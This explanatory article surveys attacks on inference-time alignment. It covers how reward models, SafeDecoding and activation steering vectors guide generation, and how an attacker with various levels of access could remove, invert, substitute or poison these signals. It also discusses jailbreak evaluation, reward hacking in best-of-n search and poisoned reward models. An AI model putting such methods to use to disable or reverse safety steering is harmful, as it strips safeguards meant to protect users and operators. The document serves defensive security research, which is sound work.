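# Attacks on Inference-Time Alignment: Reversing, Replacing and Poisoning the Steering Signal

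## What is inference-time alignment?

Inference-time alignment methods change how a language model behaves while it generates text, without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). A developer might add a fixed vector to the model's internal state to make it more honest or more likely to refuse, or might have a second model score several candidate answers and pass on only the best. The *steering signal* is whatever guides generation in this way from outside the weights. Researchers mostly build such signals to make models safer or more helpful. Attacks on inference-time alignment exploit the fact that an intruder, a supplier or a user with their own copy of the model may, like the developer, be able to change the signal without retraining the model.

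### From prompt to next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, summarize how the transformer, the standard architecture, produces the next token from a prompt. Each token in the prompt becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. In each layer, an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network transforms the result. The vector's values at any point in this process are the model's *activations*.

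After its last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. A decoding rule then picks either the most likely token or a random one drawn according to the probabilities. The program appends that token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

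An outside signal can act at the end of this process, by changing the probabilities or the decoding rule's choice from them, or in the middle, by changing the activations before any probabilities exist.

### Steering the output with a reward

The usual signal at the output end is a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x,y). Developers train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, so that the preferred one tends to score higher. The ideal way of using such a score is the reward-tilted distribution:

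p(y|x) ∝ p_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here p_base(y|x) is the probability that the unmodified model gives to response y, and p(y|x) is the probability after steering. The exponential turns the reward into a positive multiplier that raises the probability of high-scoring responses and lowers that of low-scoring ones. A large β leaves the probabilities almost unchanged, while a small β lets the reward dominate. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", because the right-hand side must still be divided by its total over all possible responses for the probabilities to sum to 1.

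As Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) recount in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, the formula is the exact solution to the problem of maximising the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty is included because a model that stays close to the base model keeps most of its abilities.

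Suppose a model has only two possible responses, equally likely, and the reward model scores the bad one 0 and the good one 1. With β at 1, the probability of the good response rises from 50% to about 73%. With β at one half, it rises to about 88%. It never reaches 100%, because tilting multiplies the odds between two responses by the exponential of their difference in reward divided by β, and no finite difference reduces a probability to zero. Steering therefore makes harmful text rarer, but the model can still produce any that the base model could. Some researchers write the formula with a weight on the reward in place of 1/β, and a weight of zero then returns the base model exactly. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) also allows negative weights, which reverse the signal, for cases where the reward model conflicts badly with what people want.

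Computing the tilted distribution directly requires a sum over every possible sequence of tokens, which is infeasible for a real model, so all practical methods approximate it.

The simplest method is best-of-n selection, in which the developer draws n complete responses from the base model, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest scorer. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) stresses that this needs only samples from the model and no changes to it, so a company can apply it to a model it rents. In the two-response example, this method returns the bad answer only if all n draws are bad, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ, or about 6% for four draws.

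In practice, best-of-n closely resembles the ideal tilted distribution but does not match it exactly. Papers had long used the formula log(n) − (n−1)/n for the drift of best-of-n from the base model, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper limit. In the two-response case, the true drift never exceeds log 2, while the formula keeps growing with n. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, proved that the gap between best-of-n and the tilted distribution, measured per token, shrinks to zero as responses grow longer. Their proof assumes that the reward is a sum of contributions from neighbouring stretches of text and that the number of samples grows exponentially with length. A safety score for a whole answer may not be such a sum, and nobody draws exponentially many samples. A softer variant, which picks among the candidates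 at random with probabilities that rise with their scores, comes closer to the tilted distribution, with an error that falls roughly in proportion to 1/n.

The other approach is to consult the reward at every token. The historical example is ARGS, which Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, built as an alternative to reinforcement learning. At each step the program takes the most probable next tokens, appends each in turn to the text so far, and computes

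score(token) = model's output for the token + w · r(text so far + token)

where w is the weight on the reward. It then takes the top scorer or samples among the candidates. On a standard set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over ordinary decoding, and GPT-4 judged its answers better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons. The first figure deserves some caution, since Khanov and colleagues measured reward with the same reward model that did the steering. Pushing w too high also made the text less coherent and eventually lowered the reward itself.

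ARGS also has a structural weakness, because its reward model was trained on complete responses but is used to score partial ones. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) attribute the poor results of ARGS in their comparison to this mismatch. Their method, LARA, adds a safety term to whatever reward a developer already uses. It combines a helpfulness score, r, and a harm score, c, from separate models as r − λc. A developer needs only a small set of prompts to find the value of λ that just meets a chosen limit on expected harm. Best-of-n with this combined score performed best among the inference-time methods they tried. When they set λ to zero, so that only helpfulness counted, the output was highly harmful according to their scoring models. A GPT judge's ratings showed much less difference, apparently because they tended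 to combine helpfulness and harmlessness into a single measure of quality.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes GGRO, a second method from 2026, which intervenes only where the model is unsure. GGRO measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. Where the spread is wide, it uses the gradient of the reward model (the direction in which a small change would raise the score) to choose a token to insert, then keeps the best of a few continuations. Lin and Zhang tested GGRO under a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded.

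| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, strong reward model | Llama 3.2 3B, weaker reward model |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 54.0% | 67.8% |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 64.8% |
| Best of 64 | 34.3% | 65.9% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 59.4% |

Steering helped a good deal in the first column and much less in the second. Both the model and the reward model changed between the two, so we can't tell from the table which mattered more, but the result is consistent with the worry that reward-guided decoding is only as good as the reward. Lin and Zhang also show this problem more directly. On a test of difficult multiple-choice questions, best-of-n accuracy first rose as they drew more samples and then fell, while the reward kept rising. Researchers call this reward hacking. The search finds answers that the reward model scores highly but that aren't good, even when there is no attacker.

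### A second model as the signal

The steering signal can also come from the token probabilities of a second language model instead of a reward, as in *SafeDecoding* (2024) by Xu, Jiang and colleagues. Their method is designed to counter jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They observed that even when a jailbreak works and "Sure" is the most likely first word, words that would begin a refusal are still among the top candidates. SafeDecoding aims to make those refusal words more likely.

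To do so they made a copy of the model and fine-tuned it on its own refusals of 36 harmful queries. This copy is the "expert". During generation both models read the prompt, and the program combines their probabilities, over tokens that both rank highly, as

P(token) = p_original(token) + α · (p_expert(token) − p_original(token))

before rescaling the results to add up to one. The difference in brackets is the safety signal. On an ordinary request the two models mostly agree, so the difference is small and little changes. On a harmful request the expert favours refusal, the difference is large, and α amplifies it. Setting α to zero gives the original model, one gives the expert, and anything higher goes beyond the expert.

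Two attacks on Vicuna, an open chat model with weak safety training, succeeded 100% of the time without SafeDecoding. With it, the attack that searches for a disruptive string of characters succeeded 4% of the time, and the one that wraps requests in nested fiction never succeeded. Scores on a general conversation test fell by about 1% on Vicuna and 5% on the better-defended Llama 2. However, SafeDecoding adjusts only the opening tokens and decodes the rest normally. In 31 of 250 responses, the model first refused and then complied.

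### Steering the activations

Methods of the second kind leave the output probabilities alone and change the internal state that produces them. They rely on a finding that recurs across many models: traits such as honesty, sentiment or refusal often correspond to directions in activation space, the space in which the vectors inside the model live. To find such a direction a developer needs two sets of prompts that differ in the trait. With a set H of harmful requests and a set B of harmless ones, the difference-of-means formula is

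v = (1/|H|) Σ h(t) over t in H − (1/|B|) Σ h(t) over t in B

where h(t) is the model's activation on prompt t at some fixed point in the network, and |H| and |B| are the numbers of prompts. In words, v is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. It has a direction, which is the line along which the two groups differ, and a length, which is how far apart they lie. Arditi and colleagues used only 128 prompts of each kind to compute it.

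Applying the vector takes one addition during generation:

h′ = h + α · v

The coefficient α sets the strength. A positive α moves the model's state toward the first group, and a negative α moves it toward the second. A vector used this way is called a *steering vector*.

The *refusal direction* is the direction in activation space that separates harmful from harmless requests and largely controls whether the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at many points in each model, which gave them many candidate directions. They kept the one that best suppressed refusals when removed and produced them when added, while leaving the model's other behavior mostly unchanged. They found such a direction in all 13 open chat models they examined, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters.

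Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) test steering as a defence in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave two current models system prompts instructing them to lie about their own mistakes or to be dismissive toward distressed users, then tried to restore good behaviour with a vector built from 50 example scenarios. This largely worked, but adding the same vector to every token made the models repeat themselves in long conversations and lose more of their general ability. Two selective versions, which change a token's activation only when it falls on the wrong side of a learned boundary, recovered about as much honesty and compassion with less damage.

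A system can also act in both places. SafeInfer, a method in the thesis *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), first adds a safety vector inside the network and then guides the output distribution toward safe text. It therefore depends on two signals, and a defender would have to protect both.

### The alternative: training safety into the weights

In most deployed chat models, safety behaviour is trained into the parameters, which is called *weight-level alignment*. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the model on good example answers, then train a reward model on human comparisons of answers, and then adjust the language model's weights so that its answers score higher on the reward model without drifting too far from those it gave before this step.

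That last stage has the same objective as the reward-tilted distribution, with the same reward and KL penalty. RLHF builds the reward model's influence into the weights, so the developer no longer needs the reward model after training. Reward-guided decoding leaves the base model unchanged, and the steering stops if the reward model stops running. SafeDecoding falls between the two because it requires fine-tuning an expert, but the model that serves users keeps its original weights.

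Training still seems to give better results than inference-time alignment. Chittepu and colleagues found that a safety-constrained form of RLHF gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of any method they compared, although best-of-n with LARA came near some of the other fine-tuned models. They tested models of about three billion parameters, far smaller than the ones most people use.

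The reasons for steering at inference time are mostly practical. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* that fine-tuning takes a lot of computing power and preference data, and requires access to parameters that the makers of many leading models do not share. Fine-tuning may also need repeating for each application, group of users and change in the safety rules. With inference-time steering, a hospital and a games company could share one base model and put different reward models on top. If a new kind of misuse appears, a developer can swap a reward model or rebuild a steering vector without retraining the main model. However, Hosseini and colleagues also note that the usual signal, a single score per response, cannot represent every pattern of preference, such as when a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

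### How researchers measure a successful attack

Researchers commonly measure attacks by their *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the attacked model's response as unsafe or as something other than a refusal. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another model, and attackers often get several tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define the rate for n requests, with up to K attempts at each, as the fraction of requests for which the judge counts at least one attempt as a success. The rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1−p)^K, so an attack that works once in a hundred tries reaches about 60% with 90 of them.

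The cheapest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to search the response for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A response that contains one counts as a refusal, and any other response counts as a success. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) still uses this method, with 30 phrases, as its main measure for about 215,000 responses, though it also reports a model's judgments.

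A model can fail to refuse a harmful request without giving a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when success meant that the answer contained no refusal phrases, but in only 4 (2.7%) when a language model judged how specific and convincing the answers were. They read 50 final answers from one of the models and found that in 31 it had simply translated the request back into English.

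The SafeDecoding results show the same gap. One attack on the undefended Llama 2 had a success rate of 18% when responses without refusal phrases counted as successes, but GPT-4 rated the average harm of the responses at 1.18 on a scale where 1 means none. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) gives part of the explanation. It found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so its answers are often of little use.

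Matching refusal phrases can also undercount successes, because a response that apologises and then complies counts as a refusal. The alternatives are imperfect too. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a trained classifier found no successes for an attack based on nested stories, while the language-model judge found 56 in 150. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. The best judge agreed with people on 92.3% of one set of responses and wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. A second set contained 330 responses, none of them a refusal, and people had labelled only 73 (22%) as successes. A rule that treats every non-refusal as a success would have reported a success rate of 100% on that set.

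Comparing two systems does not cancel out errors of this kind. If a judge misreads one model's style more often than another's, the first model will look less safe even if it isn't. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) analyzes this bias in detail. Evaluations of attacks on steering signals are especially prone to misjudgment because pushing a model's activations too far can make its text incoherent. If a reversed vector had this effect, a check for refusal phrases would count the attack as a complete success even though the attacker gained nothing.

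## Who could tamper with the steering signal, and at what point?

An attacker who can reach a steering signal has four options. For a steering vector, applied as h′ = h + α · v, *removal* sets α to zero, so the model runs unsteered. *Inversion* keeps the defender's vector v but reverses the sign of α. *Substitution* replaces v with the attacker's own vector. *Poisoning* happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts either the prompts from which the defender computes v or the finished vector file, and the defender unknowingly installs the result. All four also apply to a reward model, with the weight on the reward in place of α and the reward function r in place of v.

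Which of them is possible depends on what the attacker can touch.

| Attacker's access | Removal | Inversion | Substitution | Poisoning | Usual victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | No | No | No | Only if the operator trains the signal on user feedback | The public |
| Hosted interface that shows token probabilities | Only with a copy of the signal | Only with a copy of the signal | Partly: the attacker adds a signal on top of the operator's | No | The public |
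| Hosted interface with steering controls | If the controls reach the safety signal | If the controls reach the safety signal | Yes, for the attacker's own requests | No | The public |
| The serving system, as an insider or intruder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The operator and end users |
| An artefact the operator will install | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes | The operator and end users |
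| A full copy of an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by republishing | The public, or end users of a republished model |

The last column covers two different harms. In the first, someone misuses a model by disabling the safeguards on their own copy, or on their own requests to a hosted model. They get the output they wanted, and anyone they harm with it is outside the conversation. In the second, a supplier or intruder gives an honest operator a steering signal that doesn't do what the operator believes it does. The operator's product may then answer requests it should refuse, or mislead customers who asked ordinary questions. The difference matters for defence because checking downloaded vectors protects an honest operator but doesn't stop a user who wants the bad vector.

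### What a prompt can reach

Most users of a commercial chatbot can only send it text. If the operator steers the chatbot with a reward model r(x,y) on its own server, these users can't change the model, its weight or its sign. They choose the prompt x, which influences the response y, so they can look for a prompt on which the model mistakenly scores a harmful answer above a refusal. They have to fool the reward model one prompt at a time, whereas swapping it would affect every answer to every user.

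Fooling a steered model is also harder than an ordinary jailbreak. Under best-of-n selection, the prompt must get the base model to write harmful candidates, and the reward model must then rank one of them above any refusals in the batch. Suppose a jailbreak works 90% of the time without steering. With 16 independent candidates, the chance that all of them are harmful is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. Otherwise, the attack works only if the reward model mistakenly ranks a harmful candidate above the refusals. Real candidates are less independent, and reward models do make mistakes, which may be why best-of-n barely helped in one of Lin and Zhang's two set-ups.

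Similarly, a prompt changes h but not the steering vector's contribution, α · v, so the attacker can only try to find wording that moves h further than the vector can correct. If a system steers only when it detects danger, a prompt can also evade the detector. Goodfire, an interpretability company, demonstrated a defence in December 2024 that turned up a model's refusal feature when it detected a jailbreak pattern. A prompt that the detector misses gets no extra refusal. For that request, the effect is the same as removing the steering signal, although the attacker has no control over the signal.

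Users gain a little more power if the operator trains its reward model on their ratings of answers. Enough dishonest ratings could shift r, which would be a slow and diluted form of poisoning.

### Interfaces that expose more than text

Some hosted models return the probabilities of likely next tokens along with the text. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (*Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, 2025) built an attack that shifts a large model's token probabilities by the difference between two small models, one safe and one unsafe. They tested it on open models but argue that it could also work on closed ones that reveal part of their token scores. They left closed models to future work and describe direct use against them as "currently limited". To attack a closed model this way, the attacker would have to pick each token on their own computer and have the service continue from it,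 which an ordinary chat window does not allow.

If the operator of such a service already steers the model by multiplying token probabilities by exp(r/β), where r is a reward, an attacker could cancel the steering by multiplying them by exp(−r/β), or reverse it by multiplying them by exp(−2r/β). Both attacks require a copy of r and the probabilities of all the tokens that matter. Without those, the attacker can only add a second signal, which may not outweigh the first.

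In the attack by Zhao and colleagues, the attacker must replace the probabilities from which the program draws each token. An appendix states that the attacker has the target's parameters and runs it locally. The paper's table comparing threat models leaves out this kind of control. It lists only input strings, system prompts, model weights and decoding parameters, and marks none of them as required, so the attack appears to need almost no access. The table also gives the attack a count of zero backward passes, the compute-intensive calculations used in training. That count excludes the fine-tuning that produced the small unsafe model in the main experiments, though Zhao and colleagues also tried an untuned base model in that role. For now, the threat comes mainly from people who have their own copy of the target.

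Other services let users steer directly. Neuronpedia's *Steering* is the manual for a public interpretability site where signed-in users can upload a vector, give it a positive or negative strength, and chat with the steered model, through a web page or an API (an interface for other programs). Inversion and substitution are therefore ordinary features of the site. The models in the manual's examples are open, so a malicious user gains little beyond not having to run the model themselves.

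Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* describes a narrower service. The user names a concept, the company's software builds a vector for it from about 70 pairs of contrasting sentences, and the user picks one of three strengths. Ramp Labs calls it an experiment, not a source of revenue. Macrocosmos' *Aurelius steering competition*, by contrast, invites outsiders to submit vectors for a named concept. A server then applies them to a model, and the resulting text is used for scoring rather than sent to customers.

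Operators of hosted steering services have to decide which features users may adjust, since a control that can raise a refusal feature can usually lower it too. Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour before it released Ember, its hosted steering service. It also filtered inputs and outputs, and required safety researchers to request access to the removed features.

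The best-known chatbots offer no controls of this kind. The blogger Sean Goedecke suggests that large laboratories have little use for steering because they can train the model to behave as they want, and that people who use models through an API cannot access the activations.

### Insiders and intruders in the serving system

The serving software, which sits between the weights and the user, loads the model and answers requests. Two popular open-source serving programs, llama.cpp and vLLM, handle steering vectors differently, which affects who can change the signal.

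llama.cpp has built-in support for steering vectors, known there as control vectors. Debian's *llama-server*, a manual page from December 2025, lists settings for loading one or more vectors from files and scaling them when the server starts. According to NewReleases' *ggml-org/llama.cpp b8416*, a later version extended support to the models that still lacked it. In a feature request listed by Good First Issue, a site that collects open software tasks, a user complains of having to restart the server and reload the model after every change to a vector. A remote user therefore cannot alter the signal through these settings, and an attacker needs access to the machine or to whatever starts the program.

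vLLM cannot alter activations without an add-on. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, describe a plug-in from IBM, updated in November 2026, that supplies this ability for both offline use and live serving. The operator specifies the vector and its strength in a configuration file, and individual requests can override both. *vLLM-Lens*, a research plug-in on the UK AI Security Institute's GitHub account, accepts vectors as part of each request. It processes many requests together but applies each vector only to the request that carried it, so one user's vector does not affect another's answers. Its developers have run the plug-in, though not necessarily its steering function, on models of up to a trillion parameters.

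These overrides are convenient for research but could undermine a safety vector. If an operator installed one through IBM's plug-in and forwarded clients' settings unchecked, any client could set its strength to zero, reverse it or choose another vector. IBM presents the plug-in as a developer kit, and its documentation doesn't suggest that any public service exposes these settings to strangers. An operator can prevent this tampering by discarding the settings before they reach the model.

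An insider who can edit the configuration file controls the steering signal for everyone. Someone with that much access could often replace the whole model too, but the main advantages of changing the signal instead are convenience and concealment. Editing a number or a small file is quick and easy to undo, and it leaves the weights unchanged, so an operator who verifies the weights but not the signal would find nothing wrong.

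It is hard to say how many operators have a steering signal worth attacking. A standard vLLM installation has no activation steering to tamper with. A provider can run a reward model behind its API without any visible sign, so outsiders can't easily tell how widely companies use reward-guided decoding in their products.

### Suppliers of vectors, data and reward models

An attacker can supply the steering signal without breaking into the operator's system if the operator installs it for them. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) lists places where people already share steering material, including Hugging Face, a site for publishing models and data, which hosts ready-made vectors for open models such as Llama 3, Mixtral and Mistral Large. Free software libraries that build and apply vectors can import datasets directly from the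 same site. Aidakhmetov and colleagues acknowledge that this sharing is still small compared with the sharing of models.

In one threat model, the attacker has full access to the open model that the victim uses. The attacker publishes a set of example texts, a vector made from them, a recommended strength and a certificate that the vector comes from those texts. The vector serves its advertised, harmless purpose, such as making the model answer in Spanish, but also weakens refusals. The victim might be a company that checks the certificate, reads the texts, tries the vector on a few ordinary questions and then deploys it.

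Configuration files could carry the same risk. Ko and colleagues hope that developers will reuse one another's configurations, and a steering configuration specifies both the vector and its strength. A reward model or a set of human preference judgments from an outside source raises the same problem of trust.

A supplier can achieve the effect of any of the other attacks without access to the running system. A file labelled as a safety vector might do nothing, point the wrong way or encode a different trait. But the supplier can't control whether anybody downloads the file or keeps using it, and must guess which model the victim runs. Aidakhmetov and colleagues did not test whether a poisoned vector made for one model works on another.

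### A full copy of the model

With an open-weight model, the user is also the operator and needs no skill to remove the steering signal. If the developer recommends running the model with a reward model or a safety vector, the user can leave it out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that external safeguards in general are trivial to disable for anyone who has the model, and that a developer has no reliable way to withdraw copies once people have downloaded them. The user also doesn't need the developer's vector to steer the model the opposite way, because anyone with the weights can compute a refusal direction as Arditi and colleagues did.

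*Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2024) assumes this same kind of access, but the victims are users who ask the model ordinary questions. The attacker takes an open model such as Llama 2 and, unable to afford fine-tuning, adds a vector that makes it less truthful or more toxic. The attacker then offers the compromised model to others through a web service or a model-sharing platform.

The assumption of full access is realistic, since anyone can download these models. The assumption of a tight budget is less convincing. Zhao and colleagues note that fine-tuning on only 100 harmful examples can almost destroy a model's safety training, although they agree that doing this to a 70-billion-parameter model takes substantial resources. Casper and colleagues report that there are already thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. An attacker who can afford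 to host a public service could probably fine-tune a small model or download one of these thousands.

The distribution plan also works better on a web service than on a sharing platform. An ordinary weights file does not include a vector that separate code adds during generation, so the attacker would have to persuade people to run that code as well, or build the change into the model. On a web service, the attacker runs the server, including the code that adds the vector. Wang and Shu argue that adding a vector is stealthier than altering users' prompts, which takes extra work to conceal. But someone who runs the service can already add hidden instructions to every prompt, so the gain in secrecy seems modest.

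### Documented incidents

No one has established that a steering signal has been substituted or poisoned outside a laboratory. Aidakhmetov and colleagues show that the channels exist and that their attack works through them, but they describe no real case. Zhao and colleagues demonstrate what an attacker could do using models they ran themselves, as do Wang and Shu.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred. A well-made poisoned vector still does its advertised job, so its victim may never suspect it, and the developer has no record of private misuse of an open model. Still, most of the tampering that Casper and colleagues document is with weights. Most people who want an unrestricted model probably prefer an altered model to a vector they would have to install separately, because the altered model is a single download that works in standard software.

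## What happens if the reward model is removed, reversed or replaced?

Putting a number s in front of the reward in the reward-tilted distribution gives one formula for normal operation, removal and inversion:

p(y|x) ∝ p_base(y|x) · exp(s · r(x,y)/β)

When s is 1, the system works as the defender intended. When s is 0, the exponential equals 1 for every response, so the output is exactly that of the base model. When s is −1, the system favours the responses that the reward model scores lowest. Reversing r takes no more work than applying it, because the program runs the same reward model on the same text and no training is needed. Setting s to 1 is the best way to raise the expected reward while staying close to the base model, and setting it to −1 is likewise the best way to lower it.

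In a substitution attack, the attacker replaces the reward model r with their own. This requires a second reward model, but it lets the attacker pursue goals other than the opposite of what the defender's model rewards.

### A worked example

The effect is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). Tilting multiplies the odds between two responses by a factor, so it adds to or subtracts from the log-odds.

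Suppose an unaligned base model complies with a harmful request 70% of the time and otherwise refuses. Its log-odds of complying are log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Suppose also that the defender's reward model scores the refusal 2 points above the harmful answer, and β is 1. Steering then subtracts 2 from the log-odds, while inverting the reward adds 2.

| System | Log-odds of complying | Probability of complying |
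|---|---|---|
| Base model with the reward working | −1.15 | 24% |
| Base model with the reward removed | 0.85 | 70% |
| Base model with the reward reversed | 2.85 | 94.5% |
| Weight-aligned model, no outside signal | −4.60 | 1% |
| Weight-aligned model with the same reversed reward | −2.60 | 7% |

Compared with the working system, inversion raises the log-odds of a harmful answer by 4, because it cancels the defender's push and adds an equal push the other way. This multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55. The weight-aligned model changes far less. To bring its probability of a harmful answer to 50%, the attacker would need a signal 2.3 times as strong (4.60 divided by 2).

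Part of this contrast arises because the steered model was less safe than the weight-aligned one before the attack. Suppose the defender strengthens the reward until the steered model also complies only 1% of the time, which takes a gap of about 5.4. Removing the reward still restores 70% compliance, but inverting it now gives 99.8%, so a stronger safety reward does more damage when reversed. If the developer had instead trained that stronger reward into the weights of the same base model, applying it in reverse would only bring compliance back to 70%. The attacker would have to apply it twice to reach 99.8%.

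Best-of-n selection gives similar results. If the reward model always ranks refusals above harmful answers, the best of four draws is harmful only when all four are, which happens 24% of the time (0.7⁴). If an attacker makes the program return the lowest-scoring draw instead, the answer is harmful 99.2% of the time, because it is a refusal only when all four draws are. With the weight-aligned model, the lowest-scoring of four draws is harmful only 3.9% of the time, and the attacker would need 69 draws to reach 50%.

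The example is simplified. A real model has a vast number of possible responses, and the lowest-scoring ones may be gibberish rather than competent harmful answers. Reward models also make mistakes, and reversing one makes the system safer on requests where it wrongly prefers the harmful answer. The gap varies from request to request. An average compliance rate of 1% could also mean that the model always complies with one request in a hundred, and the attacker needs no signal for that request. The table considers only outside signals, but someone who has the model's weights could fine-tune them instead.

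### Reversing only the harm score

A reward model that measures overall quality also penalises rambling and irrelevant text, so reversing it would encourage both. An attacker can avoid this problem in systems that score harm separately. LARA, from Chittepu and colleagues, uses the combined score r − λc, where r measures helpfulness and c measures harm. Setting λ to zero removes the harm term and keeps the helpfulness term. A negative λ would reward both harm and helpfulness, which is closer to what an attacker seeking a usable harmful answer wants.

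Chittepu and colleagues prove that expected harm never rises as λ increases. They consider only λ ≥ 0, since a defender has no use for negative values. But expected harm falls at a rate equal to the average variance of the harm score divided by β, and this rate can't be negative for any λ. Expected harm would therefore keep rising, or at best stay level, as λ went below zero.

An attacker might not have to edit λ. The procedure that sets it returns zero if expected harm on the developer's calibration prompts is already within the chosen limit, so someone who filled the calibration set with innocuous prompts could switch off the safety term. Chittepu and colleagues warn that calibration may suffer when the prompts differ from real use, but they treat the mismatch as accidental rather than deliberate.

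### Early evidence that control works in both directions

Researchers steered text in opposite directions with a single signal before reward-guided decoding of chat models became common. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which steers OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 with a small classifier that estimates how likely a text is to have some attribute. Before drawing each token, PPLM shifts the model's stored activations in a direction that raises the classifier's estimate. Setting the strength of this shift to zero restores the original model.

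In the sentiment experiment, half the texts were meant to be positive and half negative. Human raters judged that 73.7% of the texts from the full method had the intended sentiment, compared with 19.3% without steering. To reduce toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues used a classifier that detects toxic text and moved the activations against its gradient. With trigger strings designed to provoke racist output, the share of toxic texts fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. With ordinary prompts that named ethnic or religious groups, toxicity fell for two groups and rose slightly for the third. An attacker could reverse this defence by deleting a minus sign. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that "nearly the same mechanism" could make a model more toxic, but they did not report trying it.

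DExperts, by Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, takes its signal from two small language models. One, the expert, has learned from desirable text, and the other, the anti-expert, from undesirable text. The program computes

P(token) ∝ P_base(token) · (P_expert(token) / P_anti-expert(token))^α

This is the tilted distribution again, applied token by token, with the log of the ratio as the reward and α in place of 1/β. Swapping the two models has the same effect as changing the sign of α.

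Liu and colleagues tested both signs of the steering signal on sentiment. On neutral prompts, GPT-2 wrote positive continuations 50% of the time. Steering raised this to 94% in one direction and cut it to under 4% in the other. Fluency fell by almost the same amount both ways, with perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, rising from 29 to about 46. This is good evidence that a signal can be equally effective with either sign, although a cheerful or gloomy sentence is much easier to write than competent instructions for something dangerous.

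Steering a model away from one kind of text doesn't necessarily push it toward the opposite kind. When Liu and colleagues removed the expert and steered only away from negative text, prompts that normally led to negative continuations produced positive ones 4% of the time, compared with 36% for the full method. Reversing a safety reward might likewise steer a model away from refusing without making it comply.

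For toxicity, Liu and colleagues tested only whether the technique could reduce it. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 52% to about 13%. They got a similar reduction on a version of GPT-3 available to them only through OpenAI's interface, which then revealed the 100 most likely tokens at each step. They warn that the technique could also generate hateful text. The defender also has to keep a deliberately toxic model as the anti-expert, and an intruder who copied that model could generate toxic text without reversing anything.

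### Reward models corrupted for training

Most research on poisoned reward models concerns training. The attacker corrupts the preference data, the reward model learns to give bad scores, and training on those scores builds the fault into a language model's weights. During reward-guided decoding, the same scores would affect answers directly, and the effect would stop when the operator replaced the reward model. The training studies therefore tell us more about how easily a reward model can be corrupted than about how a system steered by one would behave.

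*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a reward model can easily go wrong. Puri and Prakash took two leading open reward models, trained on 26 million preference pairs, and fine-tuned them on 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer gave plausible but harmful medical or financial advice. Before fine-tuning, the models preferred the harmful answer in none of 799 test pairs. Afterwards, they preferred it in at least 87.6%, and the effect extended to subjects absent from the new data, such as law and home safety. A control model fine-tuned to prefer politer medical answers chose harmful ones in only 9.5% of pairs.

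An operator might not notice the change. On a standard benchmark, the two altered versions of one reward model lost only about 5 points overall and still scored higher than the other reward model did unaltered. They also kept most of their accuracy on the benchmark's safety questions, where the worse one fell from 96.3% to 85.3%. They therefore seem to have learned something narrower than a general preference for harm.

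A reward model of this kind computes its score by comparing its final activation with a fixed direction, so changes to its activations can change the scores used for steering. In the Llama-based model, the activations for sound and harmful answers were originally 27.6 degrees apart. Fine-tuning reduced this angle to about 4 degrees or less in both the politeness control and the harmful versions. The harmful data then added a turn of about one degree, which was enough to put harmful answers ahead. The medical fine-tuning thus changed an average 37-point lead for sound advice into a 2.6-point lead for harmful advice.

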